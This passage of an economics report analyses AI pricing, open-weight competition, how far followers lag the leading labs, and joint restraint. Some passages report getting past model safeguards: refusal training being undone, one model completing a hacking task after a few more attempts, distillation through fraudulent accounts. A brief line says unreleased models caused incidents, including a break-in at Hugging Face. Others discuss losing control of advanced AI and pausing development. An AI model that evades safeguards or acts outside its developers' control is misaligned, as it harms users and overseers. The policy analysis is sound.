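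Documents and past prices are much less informative about what a firm will do next than about what it has done. In 2011 AT&T had reasonable grounds to predict T-Mobile's decline, and in 2024 the evidence of Spirit's effect on fares was stronger than anything the government had shown for T-Mobile. An investigator who ranked the two firms by their records would have expected Spirit to outlast T-Mobile. But T-Mobile was in the stronger financial position once AT&T had paid for its failed bid, because it had new spectrum and a wealthy parent company, while Spirit had mounting losses and debts to refinance.

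## What open-weight and low-cost AI models do to prices

Spirit could sell cheap seats only as long as it could afford to. An open-weight model can stay on the market even if its developer goes bankrupt, because any company with enough chips can run a copy and sell access to it. These companies, called hosts, all sell the same model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing. Only a closed model's developer and the cloud companies it licenses can sell access to that model.

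### How hosts compete over a free model

Developers and hosts charge by the token, a unit of text that averages three or four characters in English. They usually charge more for output tokens, which the model generates, than for input tokens, which it receives.

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that running some earlier models from the Chinese developer Moonshot on Nvidia's H200 chips costs $0.32 to $0.39 per million tokens when a job has eight input tokens for each output token. An independent host, Doubleword, sells one of these models, Kimi K2.6, for $0.66 per million input tokens and $3.41 per million output tokens, or about half that if the buyer can wait a day. For the same mix of tokens, the standard price averages $0.97 per million and the discounted price $0.48. The discounted price leaves 9 to 16 cents per million tokens for staff, idle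 chips and profit, and possibly more, because delayed jobs can run more slowly and cheaply.

On AMD's MI325X chips, the same models cost $0.67 to $1.19 per million tokens to run. A host with those chips would lose money at the overnight price but could profit if prices rose. Hosts therefore behave much like a competitive fringe, whose output grows with the price.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. The number of sellers there grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mainly because new firms entered to run open-weight models. In a typical week, sellers changed the price of 10.5 percent of open-weight usage, compared with 0.9 percent of closed-model usage.

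Competition among hosts is far from perfect, though. Fourteen open-weight models had ten or more hosts, but 137 had only one. Even hosts of the same model often charged very different prices, partly because some ran it faster. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10 percent increases its usage by only slightly more than 10 percent in the short run. Its revenue hardly changes while its computing bill rises by about a tenth, so it has little immediate reason to cut.

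The developer of an open-weight model earns nothing directly when an independent host sells access to it, unless the licence requires payment. The developer can still make money by running the model itself or by selling something alongside it. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, points out that Amazon can give the model away and still make money running it. Amazon also designs chips and models together, which could make its own cloud an attractive place to run Ergo.

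Selling access to a model at a low margin requires enormous volume. If a cloud company spent $100 million training a model and made 20 cents on every million tokens it served, it would need to serve 500 trillion tokens to recover the money. OpenRouter handled a little over 100 trillion in 2025, while Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry handled about that many in a single quarter.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be releasing weights mainly for longer-term reasons. If they are right, a change in developers' plans could reduce the supply of new open-weight models, though hosts could keep selling the old ones.

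### Prices and quality in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the most capable closed models, have the same list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and OpenAI's *Flagship models* page. Ergo costs $1 for input and $3 for output, so a job with eight input tokens for each output token costs about a tenth as much on Ergo as on either closed model.

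Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with open and closed rivals. The table shows three of its tests: two public benchmarks, DeepSWE for coding and Terminal-Bench Science for scientific work, and an internal Amazon test of very long tasks.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output | Coding | Science | Very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 / $40 | 75.2% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
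| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $10 / $50 | 71.2% | 67.9% | 44.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $3 / $15 (for Kimi K3) | 77.9% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| Ergo | Open | $1 / $3 | 74.2% | 21.3% | 20.5% |

The Kimi price is what Doubleword charges for immediate use of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series. Doubleword charges half as much for overnight work. For non-urgent work, Kimi's *Model Pricing* page lists K3 and K3.1 Pro at 60 percent of the standard rate.

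The two open-weight models match the closed ones on the coding benchmark, but the better of them solves less than a third as many very long tasks as Fable 5.2 does. Amazon designed the long-task test and has a product to sell, but the result does not make that product look good.

Open-weight models are not always the cheapest, either. OpenAI's mid-range closed model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs $2 and $10, less than Doubleword's immediate price for Kimi K3. OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 and $0.50, far less than Ergo.

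Prices per token can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Amazon therefore also reports the cost per task on its internal coding test, which was $1.41 for Ergo and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo solved 65.4 percent of the tasks and Kimi solved 58.6 percent. If a buyer could recognize failures at no cost and try again, each solved task would cost about $2.16 with Ergo and $2.70 with Kimi.

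### How much buyers use open-weight models

In the summer of 2025, open-weight models were cheap but brought in little revenue. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter and 96 percent of the revenue between May and September. The usage-weighted average price was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. In one week of September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's, the highest-earning open models, brought in $76,000.

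Part of the price gap could reflect differences in quality. But Demirer and colleagues compared models with the same score on an index of benchmarks and still found open-weight models 87 percent cheaper. In a 2026 version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the difference at about 90 percent.

The two research teams disagree about how far open-weight usage rose in 2025, although they used data from the same marketplace. Demirer and colleagues report that open-weight models' share of tokens climbed from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August and fell back to 25 percent by December, but their introduction says the share stayed below 30 percent. Nagle and Yue put it between 15 and 30 percent that summer. Demirer and colleagues attribute the later decline to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, which also took usage from Google and Anthropic.

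Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* shows that open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter had risen to 69.1 percent in a later snapshot. At the average prices of summer 2025, that would still give them only about 22 percent of revenue. OpenRouter is also unusual because its customers can switch models easily and many are start-ups. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handled no more than about 1 percent of all sales of this kind in 2025. Large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI may have shifted much less toward open-weight models.

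Cost does matter to those companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that fear of runaway spending was making them reconsider where they use the most expensive models. Uber said it had used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months.

### Why buyers stay with dearer models

Nagle and Yue found many cases in which buyers could apparently have used a better model for less money. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a science benchmark (75 to 67 percent) and a coding benchmark (52 to 46 percent), and it cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1. Yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. They estimate that open-weight models get 63 to 88 percent less usage than closed models with similar prices and scores.

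They then calculated what buyers would save by replacing each closed model with an open one that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Average prices would fall by about 70 percent. Across the whole market, the savings for 2025 would be $24.8 billion, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion depending on the method.

These figures are based on the assumptions that OpenRouter's customers resemble other buyers and that benchmark scores capture what buyers want. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that benchmarks leave out some of what buyers want, and describe the savings as the value buyers implicitly place on other features. Those could include trust in a brand, the cost of switching, and reluctance to use a foreign model. Demirer and colleagues add privacy and customer support. Habit probably matters too, since most firms in their data that used several models still relied on one for more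 than 90 percent of their usage.

Closed models may also be better in ways that benchmarks miss. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the most impressive recent improvements in closed models do not show up on public benchmarks. Amazon's results support this view, because a buyer could not tell from the coding benchmark alone how far apart the models are on very long tasks.

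The cost of checking a model's work makes such differences in success rates expensive. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $20 with a closed model and $2 with an open one, and an employee spends $50 worth of time checking each result. At the success rates of Fable 5.2 and Ergo on the coding benchmark, each correct result costs $93 with the closed model and $70 with the open one. At their success rates on very long tasks, each costs $96 with the closed model and $254 with the open one. A sensible buyer would use the open model for work like the coding benchmark and the closed one for very long tasks.

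OpenAI similarly argues that its most expensive model lowers the cost per task because it needs fewer tokens and fewer retries. Buyers can test this seller's claim by running that model and a cheaper one on a sample of their own work.

Usage in 2025 shows some of this sorting. Programmers on OpenRouter chose the most capable models on average, while people translating text chose much weaker ones and paid only $0.17 per million input tokens.

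### What the leading labs did in response

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tasks, at less than a twentieth of the price. Eleven days later, OpenAI released o3-mini at 63 percent below the price of o1-mini and let people use it free in ChatGPT. R1 may have influenced the price and the free access, but OpenAI had already announced the model in December.

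Closed developers seldom cut the prices of existing models that year. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and that new versions often cost the same as the ones they replaced. OpenAI's 80 percent cut to the price of o3 in June was an exception. Buyers still got more for their money, because each new version was better. The lowest price for the capability of GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, fell by a factor of about a thousand in two years.

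In the economic model in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, buyers who place a low value on AI adopt a cheap open-weight model when one enters the market, while those who place a high value on it stay with the premium product. The paper suggests that the closed developer's best response is a selective price cut for the buyers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their usage.

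OpenAI's prices in 2026 followed a somewhat different pattern:

| OpenAI model | Before the summer cuts | Late August 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (small) | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| Astra (most capable) | not yet on sale | not yet on sale | $10 / $50 |

(Prices are per million input and output tokens. The October figures are for new versions of Luna and Sol.)

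Luna's price was first cut on 30 July, according to the software company Akka, and Sol's was cut on 21 August, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The new versions followed on 22 September, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). Luna's input price fell by 90 percent in under two months and Sol's by 60 percent, while Astra entered at twice Sol's old input price. The cuts were deeper at the bottom of the range, where open-weight models are the closest substitutes, than in the middle.

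That pattern suggests, but does not prove, that cheap entrants influenced OpenAI's prices. Cheaper computing or competition from other leading labs' small closed models would also lower the prices of small models. AWS presented the price cut to Sol as giving customers more room to experiment, and did not mention rivals.

OpenAI also released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. These resemble a fighting brand, since they gave customers drawn to cheap rivals an alternative from a company that also sold expensive models. Nagle and Yue list the larger gpt-oss model among the open models that beat popular closed models on both price and benchmark scores. The closed models that were beaten include OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini.

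The release of gpt-oss only partly resembles Orange's launch of its cheap brand Sosh. Orange collected Sosh's monthly fees and could change its prices, whereas OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss and earns nothing when another company hosts it. Google had also been publishing open-weight models since early 2024, so the release did not end a shared understanding among the leading labs to keep their weights private. Luna is closer to a fighting brand, since OpenAI controls its price and earns money from its customers.

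### Do the leading labs coordinate on price?

Some features of the market for closed models make coordination easier. There are few leading labs, and their list prices are public, so a rival can see a price cut the day it happens. Anthropic and OpenAI also charge the same prices for their top models, $8 and $40, and both charged $10 and $50 for the previous versions.

Equal prices are weak evidence of coordination, because two firms competing for the same customers often match each other's prices. In this case, prices fell by a fifth while the product improved. Fable 5.2 scores 49.1 percent on one coding benchmark, compared with 32.4 percent for the version it replaced. The match is also incomplete, since Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens when a model rereads text it has recently processed, while OpenAI charges $0.40. An AI agent working on a long task may reread the same material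 many times, so the two models can cost quite different amounts for the same number of tokens.

AI firms competed on quality in 2025 by releasing a better model at the old price every few months, although their stable prices look more like coordination. Their positions also changed quickly, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each having the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point that year. A lab that expects to take the lead with its next model has much to gain by competing for its rivals' customers.

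Nagle and Yue describe coordinated pricing between a developer and the companies that sell its models. Five sellers of Claude Sonnet 4, all run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google, charged exactly the same price. Anthropic probably set the price of its own product, and the identical prices are not evidence for or against an understanding with OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, had 16 hosts competing on price and speed.

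None of this is evidence that the leading labs coordinate on price. As far as is known, Amazon, Moonshot and the hosts are ordinary competitors, and there is no price coordination for them to destabilize.

Open-weight and low-cost models may still hold prices down through ordinary competition, though nobody has measured by how much. Nagle and Yue calculate that if open-weight models disappeared and their users switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending would rise by 1 to 3.5 percent. Their estimate is based on usage in 2025, when open-weight models had a much smaller share, and assumes that closed models' prices would stay the same. Closed developers might charge more without cheap alternatives, so the true effect is probably larger.

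Competition authorities have mostly welcomed open-weight models. FTC staff wrote in 2024 that these models could reduce costs and increase choice. In its 2023 review of the industry, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority also saw them as a way to lower barriers to entry, but was unsure whether they would keep up with closed models. FTC staff also warned in 2023 about firms that are "open first, closed later", which attract users with an open release and then keep their later models private. Hosts could keep selling the old model, but it would put less and less pressure on the price of the newest closed models.

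## How followers shorten a period of restraint among leading AI labs

The leading labs hold back some of what they can build, though they have no known price agreement for open-weight models to break. A capability they withhold stays scarce only until an outside developer reaches it and sells or publishes it. How long that takes depends on the outsider's lag (the time it needs to match a capability the leading labs already have) and on how much of its progress comes from following them.

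### What the leading labs hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations, including makers of widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similarly skilled model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has seen. OpenAI started selling access to GPT-5.5 that same month, so the two labs were not both holding back their models.

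Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources said many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

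Keeping a model internal limits who can use it, but the lab's own use can still cause harm. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said the company had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to allow for more security.

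The labs have also published safety thresholds, which are capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. Each lab wrote its own thresholds and decides when a model has reached one. Governments sometimes influence releases too. In June 2026 the Trump administration was debating how two new Anthropic models should be released, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That same week, people in Silicon Valley were praising GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, for matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work.

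Joint restraint exists mainly as a proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written about pacing frontier development. Such statements might lead each lab to expect the other to hold back, and the labs could coordinate on that expectation alone. But a lab might also delay a model on its own judgement because it cannot yet control the model, and an outside observer could not tell from the delay whether the labs were coordinating.

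### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

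Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it had grown by a day every day since. The lag therefore drops when a strong open-weight model comes out and climbs until the next one. An average lag doesn't show this pattern, but a lab deciding how long it can keep a capability scarce needs to know when the next strong release will come.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, and in October 2025 it estimated about three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

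The lag in cybersecurity appears to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier. A few months before that analysis, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two organizations used different tests, so Epoch AI's larger figure does not mean that the gap widened again.

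Even for a single model, the measured lag behind the leaders depends on the test. The table compares AISI's results with those of an online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a general index.

| Open-weight model | Lag on a general index | Lag on narrow cyber tasks | Lag on simulated network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 4 months | Just under 7 months |
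| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | 5 months | More than 7 months |

The narrow tasks test particular skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code. In the simulated attacks, a model has to plan and carry out a long series of steps by itself. One simulation has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives the simulation results less weight because it has fewer simulations than narrow tasks, and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than poor hacking. Still, the results are consistent with Mozilla's finding that open-weight models can do the same job as closed ones on tasks of under eight hours, but trail them by about four months on tasks of eight to twelve hours.

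Developers can also tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. If the private benchmarks are more accurate, much of the apparent catching up comes from higher scores on familiar questions. The two sets may also measure different skills, which would explain some of the difference.

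All these estimates compare only public models. As Raschka notes, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If their internal models are as far ahead as Mills's sources say, all these estimates understate how far followers are behind the labs' real capabilities.

### From a lag to a period of scarcity

Suppose outsiders are L months behind and the leading labs stop advancing. If the outsiders continue at the pace the leaders had kept, they catch up in L months. But some of their progress may depend on the leaders, whose models they can copy and whose results show which methods are worth trying. If that part is a share d of their progress and it stops when the leaders do, the outsiders continue at only 1 − d of their former pace. Catching up then takes

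L/(1 − d) months.

The table uses lags of 3 months, which is close to Raschka's figure, and 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's range for cybersecurity. The values of d are invented.

| Share of outsiders' progress that depends on the leaders | Catch-up time with a lag of 3 months | Catch-up time with a lag of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.25 | 4 months | 8.7 months |
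| 0.5 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 26 months |

The calculation oversimplifies by assuming that the leaders' help to outsiders ends the day they pause. The leaders' public models stay on sale, so outsiders can keep copying them until their own models are as good. If copying is the only help outsiders get, they slow down only when they try to surpass those models.

Suppose a lab's internal model is three months ahead of its best public model, the outsiders are three months behind the public one, and d is 0.5. The outsiders match the public model after three months at full pace, then take another six months at half pace to match the internal one, or nine months in total. If the lab had released the internal model, they could have copied that too and matched it in six months, so keeping it internal delays them by three months.

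Outsiders may also advance at a different speed from the leaders. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. The length of task that closed models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months, so that gap equals 4.4 months of their progress. For open-weight models, it has been doubling every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would catch up in about 3.1 months if the leaders stopped, or later if part of their speed comes from copying the leaders.

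The formula leaves out other factors. An outsider may lack the chips to train a larger model, or may decide that the capability is too dangerous to publish. Growing use of AI in AI research could speed up outsiders with access to good enough models, including open-weight ones.

Followers can also weaken joint restraint before they arrive, for the same reason that expected entry weakens a cartel. Suppose joint restraint is worth 10 a month to each of two labs, perhaps because it prevents accidents and public anger. Either lab could end the restraint by releasing first, for a one-time gain of 25. If outsiders are equally likely to arrive in any month, holding back is worth 10 times the expected number of months until they do. Both labs hold back if the expected wait is three months, because restraint is then worth 30, but each would rather release if the wait is two months and restraint is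 worth 20.

If both labs knew exactly when a follower would arrive, even a long wait would not sustain restraint, because it would unravel backward from that date, as price coordination does before an expected entry. This applies only to a lab that gains by going first. A lab that expects its model to cause a disaster would not gain the 25, and can hold back whatever its rivals do.

### Distillation and theft

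The most disputed part of d is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer can send a leading model many questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. Distillation can save much of the cost of working out how to produce such answers, but it requires access to the stronger model.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' outputs in this way, and repeated the accusation to US lawmakers in February 2026. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training its R1 model on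 OpenAI's outputs, though it acknowledged that the web pages it trained on included text written by OpenAI's models.

Even if the accusations are accurate, they show little about how much the followers' progress depends on distillation. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or roughly 0.2 percent of the about 15 trillion that Moonshot used to train its Kimi K2 model. But developers can use a small set of good examples late in training to teach a model how to reason or use tools, so the exchanges may matter much more than their size suggests.

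The differences between the three companies are also hard to reconcile with a very high d. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges, yet two months later it released V4 Pro, which has the smallest lag the online tracker has recorded. DeepSeek may have collected outputs that Anthropic did not detect, or used other labs' models. It also had skilled researchers and its own published methods, which would keep producing results if the leading labs stopped.

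The labs have tried to make distillation harder. Anthropic said it had built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use and tightened its checks on new accounts. It also said it was sharing technical indicators with other labs and cloud companies, and developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning rather than the full text, and has asked organizations to verify their identity before using some models.

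This sharing is a joint measure against outsiders, much like the carbon cartel's refusal to sell graphite to EKL, though its stated purpose is to stop fraud and protect the labs' work. It has the same weakness, since an outsider can turn to whichever lab guards its outputs least. Identity checks also inconvenience honest customers, so each lab has some reason to keep its own checks looser than its rivals'.

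Keeping a model internal prevents distillation completely, but it also withholds the model from people who could use it to repair software. The limited release of Mythos Preview was a compromise, because a few known organizations are easier to monitor than millions of customers.

Theft would be much worse for the leading labs than distillation, because an outsider that stole a model's weights would have the model itself and no longer lag behind it. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) sets out the views of Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but speaks here as a private citizen. He wants labs to stop improving their algorithms until their weights and research findings are safe from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China might steal a highly advanced system during a period of very rapid progress, and the labs would then be unable to slow down even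 if they saw their own models going wrong.

### Rivals' conduct in the labs' own rules

Each of the three leading labs has written into its safety framework that what it does may depend on what other developers do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

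The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 included a similar exception in a footnote. If a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government for regulation.

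In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It dropped its promise to stop if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in advance, and it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also said it would delay development if it judged that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because, it says, they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. It adds that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

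| Framework | What it looks at | What the lab may do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier developer's release without comparable safeguards | Lower its own requirements, within limits |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whether Anthropic leads the field, and how serious the risk is | Delay development if both conditions hold |
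| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether other developers adopt similar protections | Adopt some safeguards or not |

These clauses make each lab's restraint depend on that of others, as the threat of a price war does in a cartel. They might work as threats between two leading labs, since OpenAI has some reason to keep its own safeguards if it wants Anthropic to keep strong ones. The clauses also let a lab respond to a developer of open-weight models, but they give that developer no reason to behave differently. A firm that cheats on a cartel loses money in the price war that follows, whereas a developer of open-weight models loses little when OpenAI lowers its safeguards.

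Open-weight releases are quite likely to lack comparable safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task but did it after a few more attempts. Anyone with the weights can often undo a model's refusal training, and no developer can monitor copies running on other people's computers.

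OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer guarantees little if that developer has almost no safeguards. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase is the stronger limit. A system that OpenAI runs for hundreds of millions of people could do harm that a cheaper model with the same test score would not. OpenAI would also have to decide whether a company several months behind counts as a frontier developer.

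Anthropic's 2026 condition depends more on the other leading labs than on open-weight followers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1. On public models, at least, Anthropic had no clear lead, so it had no clear duty to delay. Its internal models might have put it further ahead, but outsiders cannot check that, and Anthropic judges its own lead.

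### Whether a few months' lead is worth having

If outsiders will publish the same capability within months, a lab that holds back may seem to give up sales for nothing. This argument is strongest for misuse, because a single open-weight release is enough to give everyone a dangerous capability permanently. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. Closed labs could not have prevented this by adding safeguards to their own models.

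The argument is weaker for accidents, such as a developer losing control of its own system. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster when they build a certain kind of model. If all three go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27 percent. If two hold back for good and only the follower goes ahead, the chance is 10 percent, so their restraint still prevents most of the risk. It would achieve less if the follower were more careless than the other two, or if those two went ahead later with no better safeguards.

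A lag of a few months can also be useful if defenders use it well. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar models without the safeguards. But a lab that keeps a model secret and entirely internal postpones the danger without giving outside defenders better tools to prepare for it.

The Mythos Preview release was a rough test of this idea. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of mid-March to mid-April 2026, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The range is too wide to tell whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview itself. If it had, the organizations with early access would have had a head start of about six months.

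Six months was not long enough to finish patching the internet. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", came in October 2026, and Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the patching effort had only accelerated. Lambert takes the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working. The Firefox result points to a more specific problem, because a head start in finding flaws is of limited use if attackers can exploit a fix before users install it. Software companies could make any given lead more valuable by sending out updates faster.

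Nobody knows how many months would be enough to solve the harder problem of controlling very capable AI. Researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models, according to Mills, and insiders disagree about whether more work would produce them. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Christiano's argument that labs should stop advancing frontier algorithms until both security and alignment (getting a system to do what its developers intend) are ready. Such a pause has no fixed length, so it could outlast any lead the labs have.

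In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous and about a pause. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate their own research, more likely than not in 2027, and then probably to lose control unless they slow down substantially. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. He puts the chance of runaway progress before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50. The episode's headline quotation is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake," an objection to pausing too soon that would apply even if there were no followers.

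Automated research would change how much time a lead gives a lab. Erdil described the fast scenario, which he considers unlikely, as something like ten years of progress in six months. A three-month lead would then amount to five years of progress at the ordinary pace. If the leading lab paused, it would have five years to work on safety before followers working at the ordinary pace caught up, but only three months if they had automated their research too. A lab would therefore need to know both how far behind its followers were and how fast they could go.

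Kokotajlo does not recommend relying on such a lead. *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with colleagues, has a "good ending" in which developers pause unilaterally at the last minute to solve alignment. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called this a "terrifying path" and said not to aim for it. A lab in that position would have to recognize the danger, stop, solve the problem and resume development before a rival caught up, and it could not get more time if the work ran late.

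He and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty will be needed. Kokotajlo's team has also published an alternative scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway progress. In that scenario, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent partly on solving alignment. The deal would also bind the Chinese developers, who make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the time available for safety work would no longer depend on the American labs' lead.

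## Which AI developers would break a joint restraint, and what could bind them

Without a treaty, each developer decides for itself whether to hold back. Baker's three tests for a maverick (conduct, response to shocks, and prior features) also apply to AI developers. There is less evidence than for airlines, because AI labs have practised little joint restraint for a maverick to disrupt.

### Who signs safety promises, and who keeps them

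Northwest's rivals tested its willingness to cooperate by raising fares and seeing whether it followed. The nearest equivalent in AI is a safety promise that many developers are asked to make. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The signers included Amazon, Meta, the French developer Mistral, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), as well as the three leading labs.

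Two years later, Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers.

| Developer | Score in July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Published safety framework | Signed the Paris Call in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | No |
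| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | Yes |

The index did not grade Moonshot or Amazon, which make the strongest Chinese and American open-weight models. Amazon published a framework in February 2025. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A low score may therefore partly reflect disagreement with the institute, but whether a developer has published a framework is a matter of fact.

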